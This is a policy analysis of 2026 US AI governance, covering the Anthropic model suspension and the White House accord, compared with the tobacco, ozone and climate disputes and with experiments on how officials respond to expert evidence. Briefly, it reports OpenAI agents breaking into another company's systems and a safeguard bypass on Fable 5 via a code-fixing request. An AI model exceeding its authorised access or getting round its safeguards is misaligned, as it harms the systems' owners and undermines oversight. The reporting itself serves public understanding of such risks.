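Ten days later the government did require a licence, under a different law. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a more restricted relative of Mythos 5, to the general public. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to stop any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from using either model without government permission. His letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

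Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Press reports traced the decision to a warning from another US company, whose researchers had found a way round the models' safeguards. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis to fears of misuse, but that a worldwide ban on access by foreign nationals was unprecedented.

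Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputed the evidence for the directive. The government had given the company only verbal evidence. Anthropic understood that someone had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards by asking the model to read a particular set of code and fix its flaws. It said the flaws found this way were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases.

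This reversed the usual positions. The administration had promised not to burden developers but was acting on evidence it would not publish, while Anthropic, which had long warned about AI risk, was asking for better proof. Anthropic wanted its product back on sale, but it also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Its demand for evidence was therefore not an argument against regulation in general.

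The restriction lasted 18 days. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a group of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the rest of the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks and to cooperate with the government (DW). Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the directive beforehand and that no such review was required (S&P Global, 2026).

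At the same time, OpenAI released its new model first to a small group of partners at the government's request, having shared their names with the government. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) calls the combination of letters, reviews and requests an "ad hoc regulatory regime" and reports that OpenAI considered the reviews unsustainable.

### The September accord and the December deadlines

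On 29 September Trump published an accord signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" in the accord's title is the president's preferred name for AI in general, so the accord is not specifically about machines that surpass humans. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

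On 3 December, the AI companies and the chairs of the administration's AI task force agreed that the companies would hire auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards would follow in January. The accord goes further than the laws in California and New York because it calls for outside audits, and these would start sooner than the audits in Illinois.

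But the accord is voluntary, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of it as "nonbinding". A company that misses a deadline may face embarrassment or pressure from the White House, but the accord imposes no fine. If a company hires an auditor before the standards exist, it is also unclear what the auditor will check. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to make the commitments legally binding.

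### Whether a demonstration moved policy

The sequence suggests that Mythos led officials to act when years of argument between experts had not. Officials who had dismissed talk of safety in 2025 were asking for early access to models within two months of Mythos's release, even though experts still disagreed about the chance of catastrophe. The order dealt almost entirely with hacking, the ability that Mythos had shown, and did nothing specific about loss of control. If officials had become more worried about AI in general, the order would probably have been broader.

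This fits the 2023 adversarial collaboration, where the sceptics expected a demonstration of dangerous abilities to change their views far more than debate had. But the officials of 2026 were responding to a danger that nobody seriously disputes, the hacking of computers by criminals and foreign governments, so Mythos only had to show that AI could make it worse. A demonstration would have to show much more to persuade a sceptic that AI might kill everyone.

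The abandoned signing in May is evidence that the demonstration was not enough by itself to make Trump sign. He knew about Mythos when he called off the ceremony, and his stated objection was about America's lead. No comparable new demonstration seems to explain why he signed 12 days later. The shorter access period may have helped. NOTUS also describes weeks of argument inside the administration between officials who wanted to prepare for AI's effects and those who wanted to regulate companies lightly. Concern about competition seems to have shaped what Trump was willing to sign, although evidence of the danger had brought the issue to him.

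National security is the most serious alternative explanation. The directive on Fable and Mythos was the strictest federal measure of the year, and Lutnick justified it by citing the danger that foreign intelligence services would use the models. In 2025 officials had cited competition with China as a reason not to regulate AI, but in 2026 they cited China as a reason to restrict it. The models' capabilities still mattered, because there would be little reason to keep a harmless model from a rival, but officials acted when they could describe the danger as a foreign threat. That is harder to do for an AI that might escape its developer's control.

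The causes of the accord are less clear. It came five months after Mythos, two months after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another company's systems, and five weeks before the midterm elections. Open Magazine reports that at the White House, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. This suggests that public opinion played some part. The elections can't explain everything, because the task force set its deadlines for a month after the vote. Candidates also had a financial incentive to favour the industry, because Leading the Future, a political fund backed by Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz, had raised over $100 million to support those who did.

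Throughout this period, Congress gave no agency the power to stop an unsafe release, even though Anthropic said it wanted such a law. The order of 2 June ruled out licensing, and the accord left companies to choose their own auditors. Fable 5 was already public when the government intervened with the export-control directive, so the directive did not block an initial release, the event LEAP's panel had been asked to forecast.

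The legal basis for intervening again is also uncertain. Mayer Brown points out that the Commerce Department had long held that using software remotely is not an export. The firm also notes that a bill in Congress would give the department the authority over remote access that Lutnick, in his letter, assumed it already had. One of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the directive, arguing that it exceeded the government's powers.

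## Tobacco, ozone and climate: earlier cases of disputed science

It is too early to judge the federal measures of 2026, but the earlier disputes over smoking, the ozone layer and climate change allow a comparison of when scientists reached agreement and when governments acted.

| Subject | Early warning | Broad scientific agreement | Main government action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | Studies linking it to lung cancer, 1950 | US Surgeon General's report, 1964 | US warnings on packs, 1966; US ban on broadcast advertising, 1971; US power to regulate cigarettes as a product, 2009 |
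| Ozone layer | Theory that industrial chemicals destroy ozone, 1974 | International assessment of the theory, 1986; proof that the chemicals caused the Antarctic ozone hole, 1988 | US ban on most spray cans that used the chemicals, 1978; Montreal Protocol, 1987 |
| Climate | First calculation of warming from carbon dioxide, 1896 | UN climate panel finds a "discernible" human influence, 1995, and calls humans "very likely" the main cause, 2007 | Framework convention, 1992; Kyoto Protocol, 1997; Paris Agreement, 2015 |

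### How tobacco companies produced doubt

In December 1953 executives of several US cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss the evidence against smoking. They decided to call for more research instead of attacking the findings directly, according to Kayser-Bril's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026). The next year six manufacturers set up a research committee, which offered well-paid work to scientists willing to question the evidence, as the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Blowing Smoke* recounts.

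Leaks and lawsuits later exposed what the companies thought in private. In July 1963, about six months before the Surgeon General's report, a lawyer for the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson assessed the damage the report might do to the industry and wrote that nicotine was addictive (PBS's *Addison Yeaman Memo*). In 1994, seven tobacco executives told Congress they believed nicotine was not addictive.

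A 1969 Brown & Williamson document contains the phrase "Doubt is our product" (quoted in SourceWatch, *Smoking and Health Proposal*). In 1972 Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobby group, wrote that for nearly 20 years the industry had followed a "holding strategy" of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it" (SourceWatch).

The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway made this history widely known in their 2010 book *Merchants of Doubt*. They argue that industries and a few sympathetic scientists used the same method against rules on acid rain, ozone and climate. Some of these scientists, including the physicist Fred Singer, took part in several of the disputes.

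Companies can mislead officials without faking any results. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) presents a mathematical model of what Oreskes and Conway call the "tobacco strategy". In the model, an industry publicises independent studies that favour it, and funds its own studies but publishes only the helpful ones. The strategy can work very well even on policymakers who respond rationally to all the evidence they see.

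A simple example with invented numbers shows how selective publication can mislead an official. Suppose a product is harmful, and each small study has an 80% chance of detecting the harm. If the product were safe, each study would have a 20% chance of finding harm by mistake. An official who starts at even odds sees ten independent studies, of which eight find harm and two do not. Each result changes the odds by a factor of four, so the odds that the product is harmful are now 4⁸⁻², or 4,096 to 1. The industry then pays for 40 more studies. As expected, 32 find harm and eight do not, and the industry publishes only those eight. The official now sees eight studies that find harm and ten that do not. If the official treats these as a fair sample, the odds fall to 4⁸⁻¹⁰, or 1 to 16, which is about a 6% chance that the product is harmful.

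An official who knew about the 32 missing studies would not make this mistake, which is an argument for making companies disclose their tests.

Scientific agreement led to some action on smoking. The first US warning labels appeared two years after the Surgeon General's 1964 report, but the law that required them also barred states from requiring any other health warning on packs. Congress did not let a federal agency regulate cigarettes as a product until 2009.

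Scientific doubt can't explain all of that delay, because the industry also used other arguments. Panzer's memo listed the public's right to smoke as part of the strategy. *INDRA* (2026), a study of industry archives, describes how Philip Morris organised support for the American Civil Liberties Union to present smoking as a free speech issue. When smokers sued, companies argued that everyone had always known the risks, according to the historian Robert Proctor in Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007). One would expect this mix of arguments if interests drove the opposition. Still, the companies spent heavily on promoting doubt for decades, so they evidently believed the appearance of disagreement protected them.

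### The ozone treaty came before the proof

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. In 1985 governments signed a convention that provided for research and monitoring but set no controls (IISD, *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*). The same year, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. A DuPont spokesman said in 1986 that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation" (*This Day in History*).

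Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. In *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*, the atmospheric scientist Daniel Albritton describes what their scientific advisers had told them. Models predicted that if CFC emissions kept growing by 3% a year, the world would lose about 10% of its ozone in less than 75 years. A freeze on emissions would keep the average loss to about 2% at most, but the loss could still reach 7% at the latitude of Oslo and Helsinki.

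The advisers disagreed about whether the damage had begun. Satellites had recorded a 13% fall in ozone at high latitudes and altitudes, more than the models predicted. Some scientists thought that the satellites' sensors had drifted and that six or seven years of data were too little to establish a trend. They also had not agreed on what caused the Antarctic hole, so nobody offered it to the negotiators as a reason for the treaty. The hole may still have added to the political pressure, and IISD credits it with spurring governments to act.

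The treaty required countries to freeze their use of CFCs and then cut it to half the 1986 level by 1999. It also scheduled scientific reviews, so that governments could change the limits as evidence came in. In March 1988 scientists proved that CFCs had caused the Antarctic ozone hole, and governments eventually extended the controls from eight substances to more than 90, according to Richard Benedick, who had led the US negotiators. CFCs stay in the air for about a century, so a modest early cut would do more good than a drastic later one. Because governments could tighten the treaty later, they could make the early cut without first agreeing how far to go.

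Governments acted on ozone before the theory was proven, but their advisers broadly accepted it and its predictions, which an international assessment had set out in 1986. Benedick calls a shared body of data and analysis the "prerequisite" for a deal.

Costs mattered too. Sarewitz (2004) points out in *How science makes environmental controversies worse* that DuPont's invention of alternatives to CFCs gave companies a reason to accept a phase-out. The industry also behaved differently from the tobacco companies at least once. When the British government stopped funding the scientists who were measuring Antarctic ozone in 1985, the US chemical manufacturers' association paid instead. It opposed controls but wanted the uncertainty resolved so that its members could plan.

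Sunstein (2008), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, attributes American support for the ozone treaty and rejection of the later Kyoto Protocol on climate mainly to how each treaty's costs compared with its benefits. Sunstein notes that the United States stood to gain from acting on ozone even if it acted alone. Orszag and Dinan (2008), in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*, write that Britain took the reverse position, since it was reluctant to limit CFCs but supported limits on greenhouse gases. Both governments had access to the same science, so the science alone cannot explain why their positions differed.

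### Climate policy lagged behind the science

In the summer of 1987 Benedick proposed a formal international body to assess climate science. Some Reagan administration officials who had recently tried to remove him as ozone negotiator supported the idea because they hoped it would give governments more control over the science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) began work in 1988. In 2001 it judged that humans had "likely" caused most of the recent warming. It raised this to "very likely" in 2007 and "extremely likely" in 2013, and in 2021 it called human influence "unequivocal".

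Climate policy did not keep pace with the science. The Kyoto Protocol set a target for industrial countries to cut emissions to about 5% below 1990 levels by 2012, but the United States never ratified it. The Paris Agreement lets each country choose its own target, and the United States has joined it twice and left it twice. By 2021, the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were more than 50% higher than in 1990.

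Manufactured doubt helped delay action on climate change. *INDRA* reports that fossil fuel companies had known since the 1950s that their products contributed to climate change, and that they funded contrarians and sympathetic think tanks. Casper and colleagues quote Singer's 1990 claim that the science was "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time".

But people could accept the science and still oppose the Kyoto Protocol. The 1999 paper *Benefits & Costs of Kyoto* estimated that the treaty would change temperatures by less than 0.1°C over the following century. It argued that "delay is not denial" and recommended letting emissions grow for a few decades while cheaper technology developed.

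Agreement that humans were warming the planet was therefore not enough to produce strong policy. It left open how bad the effects would be, when they would come and who should pay. Benedick said in 2001 that this was the critical difference from ozone, where the negotiators could see that the consequences would be global and deadly within decades. Policy might have been even slower without the IPCC, and a single case isn't enough to rule that out.

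### Sarewitz on disputes that science cannot settle

If Oreskes and Conway are right, exposing the doubt as artificial should help end the dispute. Sarewitz, who studies science policy, thinks more research often makes environmental disputes worse, even when every scientist is honest. In his view, nature is so complicated that each side can find sound evidence for the policy it already prefers.

One of his examples is a proposed experiment to measure ocean warming by sending sound long distances underwater. Biologists feared it would harm whales. The National Research Council reviewed the question and could neither confirm the harm nor rule it out. Oceanographers took this as permission to proceed, and biologists took it as support for their objection. The two groups wanted to protect different things, so a better estimate of the risk would not necessarily have reconciled them.

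Research can also increase uncertainty. For more than a decade, scientists estimated that between 0.1 and 1 millimetre of water a year seeped through the rock at Yucca Mountain, the proposed US store for nuclear waste. Critics pushed the government to dig a tunnel and take samples, and a group of outside experts then put the figure between 1 and 30 millimetres. Congress and President George W. Bush approved the next step in 2002 anyway. Sarewitz attributes this to Republican control of the government, not to new scientific agreement.

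Sarewitz recommends that politicians argue about values openly before they ask for more research. Politicians who then chose not to act could no longer claim to be waiting for the next study. *The Trouble With Climate Science* (2010) makes a similar case. It notes that after 20 years and $25 billion of US government research, the political fight over climate was more bitter than ever.

Sarewitz's account fits climate better than tobacco. He does not excuse deliberate manipulation of facts, but he thinks that ending it would barely change the pattern he describes. That is hard to believe of smoking, where companies paid to prolong the dispute. His climate evidence is also out of date. In 2004 he noted that the IPCC's range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide, 1.5 to 4.5°C, had not narrowed in more than two decades. In 2021 the IPCC narrowed it to between 2.5 and 4°C. The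 political fight continued anyway, which supports his larger point.

The evidence on AI counts somewhat against Sarewitz, who expects disagreements about a risk to reflect values and scientists' disciplines. Koçak and colleagues traced few disagreements about existential risk to values, and profession mattered little among LEAP's forecasters.

### The tobacco comparison for AI

*AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) compares AI researchers and executives who have a financial interest in avoiding regulation to the tobacco and oil companies that denied the dangers of their products. Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, compare technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's search for friendly academics. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute recommended their study to a journalist, and it became the basis of the Jacobin article *Big Tech Is Taking Cues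 From Big Tobacco's Playbook* (2023).

Casper and colleagues print three unattributed calls for more evidence and ask readers to guess the subject of each. The passages come from a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress on smoking, Singer's 1990 passage on climate, and the congressional letter against SB 1047. Their resemblance is a reason for suspicion but weak evidence of bad faith. The Surgeon General had already reported by 1965 that smoking causes lung cancer, whereas there was no comparable finding on AI catastrophe in 2024.

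Other critics think AI companies have reversed the tobacco industry's strategy. Kayser-Bril argues the companies exaggerate future dangers to draw attention away from present harms such as discrimination. In *The AI distraction machine*, Mulgan (2026) says the companies talk endlessly about existential risk while blocking new rules. Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, considers the companies' influence over regulation a more immediate danger than extinction.

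Alexander (2026) argues in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that the warnings about AI are sincere. Dario Amodei was debating the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, while LeCun, who is not worried, now runs an AI company. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027* and so has a side in the debate, but a sales motive doesn't easily explain why Amodei was already debating the danger in 2013.

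A warning can be sincere and still benefit the company that gives it. According to The New Republic, Amodei proposed in June 2026 that the government have the power to "block or deter deployment" of models it considers too risky. Philip Morris also came to support regulation with the 2009 tobacco law, which rivals said would protect its lead in the market. But it did so more than 40 years after the Surgeon General's report, whereas Amodei is asking for rules while the danger is still in dispute.

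No internal documents have shown an AI company privately accepting a danger that it denied in public. Such documents may still exist, since outsiders saw few of the tobacco companies' internal documents until the 1990s. Lawsuits uncovered many of those and could do the same for AI. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) describes a growing number of cases, including one by Florida against OpenAI. Most concern harm to users, so they may reveal little about existential risk.

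The comparison is weakest on measurement, because superintelligence does not exist yet and can't be observed the way researchers observed lung cancer among smokers. Amodei told CBS News that some of his claims can be checked now, but that for others "it will depend on the future". Ozone is a closer case, because governments acted on a prediction. But ozone scientists could use a tested theory to estimate roughly how much damage to expect, and industry could replace CFCs with other chemicals. AI researchers have no such theory, and a company can't replace its most capable model with a harmless one that does the same work.

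Smoking, CFCs and greenhouse gases all turned out to be dangerous, so these cases make past sceptics look worse than a sample that included false alarms would. For example, the United States required a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin in 1977, after tests on rats, but dropped the warning in 2000 because the way saccharin caused tumours in rats did not apply to people.

Tegmark hopes that AI companies will calculate the probability of losing control of a superintelligence. He told The Guardian that agreement on a figure among several companies would create the "political will" for global safety rules (*AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*). The ozone negotiators benefited from shared estimates, but they also had affordable substitutes. Climate negotiators have had shared estimates for decades, yet the countries with the most to lose from strict limits have still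 resisted them.

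## Whether expert consensus moves legislators

Tegmark hopes that an agreed figure for AI risk would create political will, which assumes that officials care what experts agree on. Researchers have tested this by giving expert evidence to randomly chosen officials and comparing them with officials who did not receive it. Officials usually change their views when they receive a clear finding, but the effect on what they do is smaller and less certain. Very few of these experiments involve telling officials that experts disagree, though any honest account of AI risk would have to mention that disagreement.

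### Officials who read a clear finding

Lee (2021), in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, surveyed local and state policymakers across the United States and gave them established expert findings on needle exchanges, genetically modified crops and rent control. Lee chose issues where some of the evidence would be unwelcome to Republicans and some to Democrats. Policymakers moved their beliefs and policy preferences towards the evidence whether or not it suited their side.

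Lee compared officials who saw the evidence with officials who did not, and also compared the same officials' views before and after they saw it. People who answer the same question twice, with evidence in between, may guess what the researcher hopes to find. Comparing two groups reduces this problem, and both methods gave the same result.

Hicks, Bondi and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, reran Lee's analysis on Lee's own data and obtained nearly identical results, though they found some minor inconsistencies between the code and the published article. Their work shows that the calculations were sound, but not that a new group of officials would respond the same way.

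Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* describes a newer experiment that varied the quality of the evidence. The political scientist Daniel Bergan and colleagues recruited 232 elected local officials, including mayors and school board members. Each official read either strong or weak evidence on two of four policies: cash assistance, rent control, stand-your-ground laws and a policing strategy called focused deterrence. The strong evidence came from several studies with large samples, and the weak evidence from a single small study or an anecdote.

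Strong evidence raised officials' support for a policy by about one point on a seven-point scale, while weak evidence hardly changed it. Conservatives were less persuaded by the evidence on cash assistance, even when it was strong, but ideology made little difference on policing or self-defence laws. The officials may not have been typical. The researchers drew on a database of more than 15,000 people, and if they invited everyone in it, fewer than 2% took part. Officials who volunteer for a survey about evidence may care about evidence more than their colleagues do.

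Officials who read the strong evidence became more favourable to rent control, although most economists are sceptical of it. Good studies selected from one side of a debate can therefore move officials away from what most experts think, so officials who respond to strong evidence are not necessarily responding to consensus.

### Briefings in a state legislature

Zelizer (2018), in *Legislating while Learning*, measured officials' public behaviour rather than their survey answers, which have no consequences for them. In 2015 Zelizer worked as an unpaid intern for the veterans' caucus of a Southern state legislature and offered private briefings to 76 of the 99 members of its lower house. For each legislator, Zelizer randomly picked four of the 16 bills on veterans' affairs. A briefing covered what the bill would do, the problem it addressed and its cost. The caucus took no position on the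 bills.

Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills on which Zelizer had briefed them, compared with 8.1% of the others. After adjusting for differences between bills and between legislators, the effect was 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 8.4. That is large relative to the 8.1% rate without a briefing, but it amounts to about one extra cosponsor for every 20 briefings.

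Only one of the 16 bills drew any votes against it on the floor, so the experiment provides little evidence about voting. The briefings pointed out a serious drafting error in that bill, which the sponsor corrected before the vote. About 93% of the legislators who had not heard about the error voted for the bill, compared with about 76% of those who had. Zelizer warns against reading much into a single bill picked out afterwards. If the effect is real, some legislators may have been reacting to a problem that no longer existed. This risk may be greater for AI policy, because evidence about AI models goes out of date much faster than evidence about most bills.

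*How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer 2018) reports that the briefings persuaded legislators who were already inclined to support a bill, but not those who were unlikely to support it. One explanation is that legislators cosponsor a bill only when their support passes some threshold. A briefing might make everyone slightly more favourable, but only those already close to the threshold would cross it.

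Information can also reach legislators through their colleagues. Members of this legislature shared offices, and Zelizer repeated the experiment in 2016 to see whether briefing one legislator also affected their officemate. In the Niskanen Center podcast interview *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022), Zelizer says the effect on officemates was about 60% as large as the effect on the legislators who were briefed, but expects it to be much smaller on contested subjects, where legislators already know more.

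In the same podcast, the political scientist Christian Fong describes his study of votes in Congress, which looked at members who joined a committee mid-session, when little else was changing. Colleagues who had often cosponsored a member's bills then voted with that member about four more times per session on the committee's subjects. Four votes are few among hundreds, but these colleagues already agreed 73% of the time, which left few disagreements to remove. Experts might therefore have more influence by informing the few legislators whom others consult on AI than by addressing the whole chamber.

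Group discussion may work differently from private briefings. Zelizer also ran an experiment in which a caucus discussed some bills and not others, and found that discussion seemed to reduce the partisan divide among a bill's supporters. Lee-Whiting, Krashinsky and Roelofs reanalysed the experiment using several alternative methods, and its main results held up.

### Who delivers the evidence

Much of the expert advice that legislators receive on AI comes from companies and advocacy groups with a position on the bill. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, tested whether such sources can persuade. In the 2016 experiment, some legislators received their briefings from the caucus staffer and others received the same information from a disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues. The table gives the share of bills that legislators cosponsored:

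| Experiment | No briefing | Staffer's briefing | Campaigner's briefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 8.1% | 13.5% | Not tested |
| 2016 | 16.3% | 26.7% | 13.5% |

Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators listen to a neutral staffer but are wary of lobbyists. The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. By chance, the staffer had briefed legislators on two bills that were popular anyway. Adjusting for that reduced the staffer's effect in 2016 from more than 10 points to 4 (standard error 3.1), so the true effect could easily be zero. The campaigner's effect was −1.2 points (standard error 2.1). Chance could therefore also explain the difference between the two messengers.

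In three further experiments, professional lobbyists sent research on education funding to about 200 members of a Northern legislature. None of the three had a significant effect, but the researchers measured support by counting tweets, and hardly any legislators tweeted about the funding. In the last experiment, no legislator in either group tweeted about it.

Camp and colleagues also describe a study by other researchers in which lobbying changed legislators' positions only when the lobbyist took a member of staff out to dinner. The quality of the arguments was presumably the same in either setting. If access and personal relationships matter this much, a change in the scientific evidence might have little effect on whether lobbying succeeds.

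### Mayors in Brazil and local officials in six countries

The best evidence that research can change policy comes from experiments in 2,150 Brazilian municipalities, reported in *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021). Mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, and they changed their beliefs after seeing the results. They valued large studies more than small ones, which suggests they considered the quality of the evidence.

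In a second experiment, Hjort and colleagues told some mayors about research on reminder letters to taxpayers, which made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the letters. This result is much more persuasive than a survey answer because it measures real policy. But reminder letters are cheap and simple, they bring in money, and no industry has a reason to fight them, so a mayor who learns that they work has few reasons not to use them. AI audits, by contrast, impose at least some costs on companies, and a ban on releasing a model could impose very large ones.

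Pereira, Giger and colleagues studied a more divisive subject, climate change, in *Encouraging politicians to act on climate*. In 2021 an Oxford University programme emailed local officials in France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States, inviting them to an online seminar on cutting emissions. Some invitations came from a climate scientist and others from a local councillor. 5,298 officials opened the email, and the researchers tracked which links they clicked.

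European officials were 2.3 percentage points more likely to click on a link when the invitation came from the scientist. American officials were 4.2 points less likely, but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance. Among Americans who had run for office under a party label, the scientist's name lowered interest by 14.7 points for Republicans and 7 for Democrats. Only the Republican figure was statistically significant, and the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance. Both senders were British, so some Americans may have objected to a foreign expert rather than to climate science.

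Nineteen days later, the researchers checked whether officials clicked on a link to join a campaign for net zero emissions, and found that the scientist's invitation made no detectable difference. An email is a weak form of persuasion, but the result fits a pattern in which experts get an official's attention more easily than a commitment.

Pereira and colleagues also told some officials how many of their own constituents supported climate action. This did not increase interest on average, but in the United States it made officials respond more closely to local opinion. For each extra 5 points of local support, the chance of clicking rose 10 points more among officials who had received the figures than among those who had not. Expert agreement may therefore influence American officials partly by changing their voters' opinions.

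### Better informed and just as divided

Republican and Democratic officials disagree about the facts, even if they accept evidence that does not suit their party. For *More Accurate, But No Less Polarized*, Lee, Nyhan and colleagues surveyed 743 state and local officials and 2,000 members of the public in 2017, and added data on two further questions from other surveys. The questions covered voter fraud, climate change, the safety of genetically modified food and unemployment, among other matters of fact. Officials were more accurate than the public on every question, by 0.09 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. But Republican and Democratic officials were generally as far apart as Republican and Democratic voters, and on voter fraud they were further apart.

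The two results are compatible, because evidence can move both parties without reducing the distance between them. Suppose Republicans rate a policy at 3 on a seven-point scale and Democrats at 5. If strong evidence moves everyone up by one point, as in the experiment by Bergan and colleagues, they end at 4 and 6, still two points apart. Whether a bill passes then depends on how many people have crossed from opposing it to supporting it.

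Other research finds that politicians misread evidence that conflicts with their views. Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues, in *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2019), gave 954 Danish politicians figures that compared the performance of public and private services. The politicians tended to interpret the figures in line with their prior attitudes, and those attitudes had more influence when the researchers supplied more evidence.

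This finding is compatible with Lee's because the tasks were different. Lee told officials what experts had concluded, whereas the Danish politicians had to interpret numbers themselves, which left more room for wishful reading. Like the Danish politicians, an official who studies AI risk has to interpret the evidence, including test results, incident reports and forecasts that experts themselves read in opposite ways. The Danish finding suggests that more evidence of this kind could leave politicians on both sides more confident in what they already thought.

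A citation study that Tran and colleagues mention suggests that politicians of different parties may not see the same research. The experiments avoid this problem by showing everyone the same page.

### Consensus messages to the public

A consensus message tells people what share of experts agree with a claim. Researchers have tested such messages far more often on the public than on officials, usually with the statement that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate.

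*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) is the broadest of these studies, with 10,527 participants. Before reading anything, they underestimated the scientific consensus by 12 percentage points on average. The researchers measured the effect of the message with Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. The right-hand column converts it into a more familiar form, assuming that answers follow a bell curve:

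| Outcome | Effect (*d*) | Share of people without the message who score below the average person with it |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived agreement among scientists | 0.47 | 68% |
| Belief that climate change is real and caused by humans | 0.06 to 0.10 | 52% to 54% |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 | 52% |
| Support for public action | No direct effect | 50% |

The last column would read 50% throughout if the message had no effect. People learned what scientists think, but their own beliefs changed by at most about a fifth as much, and the message did not directly make them more willing to support action. An earlier meta-analysis cited in the study also found that these and similar messages had no effect on support for public action.

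Some participants also read that 88% of surveyed scientists from the UN climate panel considered climate change a crisis. This stronger message had no additional effect on belief, worry or support.

The results on polarisation are more encouraging. The messages worked better on people who trusted climate scientists less and on people with right-leaning views, who had more to learn about the consensus. However, the sample was not representative. About 68% of participants had a university degree and 82% lived in urban areas, and many had probably seen the 97% figure before.

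It is uncertain how far results from the public apply to politicians. Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, re-examined a comparison of the two groups and confirmed a strong correlation between the attitudes and decisions of political elites and those of the public. But they doubted whether existing studies could show that the groups respond alike to experiments, because too many of those experiments had no clear effect on either group. Elites and the public may still respond differently to a message strong enough to have an effect.

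### When people can see that experts disagree

Telling people that experts agree can have limited effects even when agreement is nearly complete. Visible disagreement seems to reduce support more than agreement raises it. For *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy* (2014), Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen told Americans about different levels of agreement among scientists and found that even modest dissent lowered support for environmental policy.

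Toby Bolsen and James Druckman use "politicisation" to mean stressing the uncertainty of science to cast doubt on a consensus. In *Counteracting the Politicization of Science* (2015), they tested messages about new energy technologies and found that politicisation undermined the effect of telling people what scientists had found, although warning people in advance could protect against this. Pereira and colleagues cite their later work as evidence that politicising climate science can reduce the public's trust in experts.

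These studies help explain why the tobacco companies paid to spread doubt, and they are the best experimental support for the idea that disagreement itself can delay policy. If dissent lowers public support for a rule, and politicians respond to public support, dissent could delay the rule even if no politician consciously waits for experts to agree. Nobody has tested that whole sequence in one experiment, though, and it is uncertain how reliably politicians respond to public support. In the study by Pereira and colleagues, American officials responded to information about local opinion, but British officials did not.

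Warning an audience that some people exaggerate scientific uncertainty protects it against manufactured doubt. The same warning could mislead people about AI catastrophe, because experts do disagree about that risk.

### What the experiments imply for AI

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned legislators to learn how far experts agree or disagree about AI risk and then measured their support for a rule. Field's survey came closest to testing persuasion on the subject, but it gave its short passages to researchers, and the passages contained arguments, not information about what other experts think.

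Expert evidence would probably be less effective in the AI debate than in the existing experiments. Most of those experiments presented a settled finding about a local or low-profile matter, such as taxpayer letters or benefits for veterans. Few legislators had made public commitments on these subjects, and few companies were spending money to change their minds. By the time of the main votes on AI, however, many legislators had heard from lobbyists on several sides, and party leaders had taken positions.

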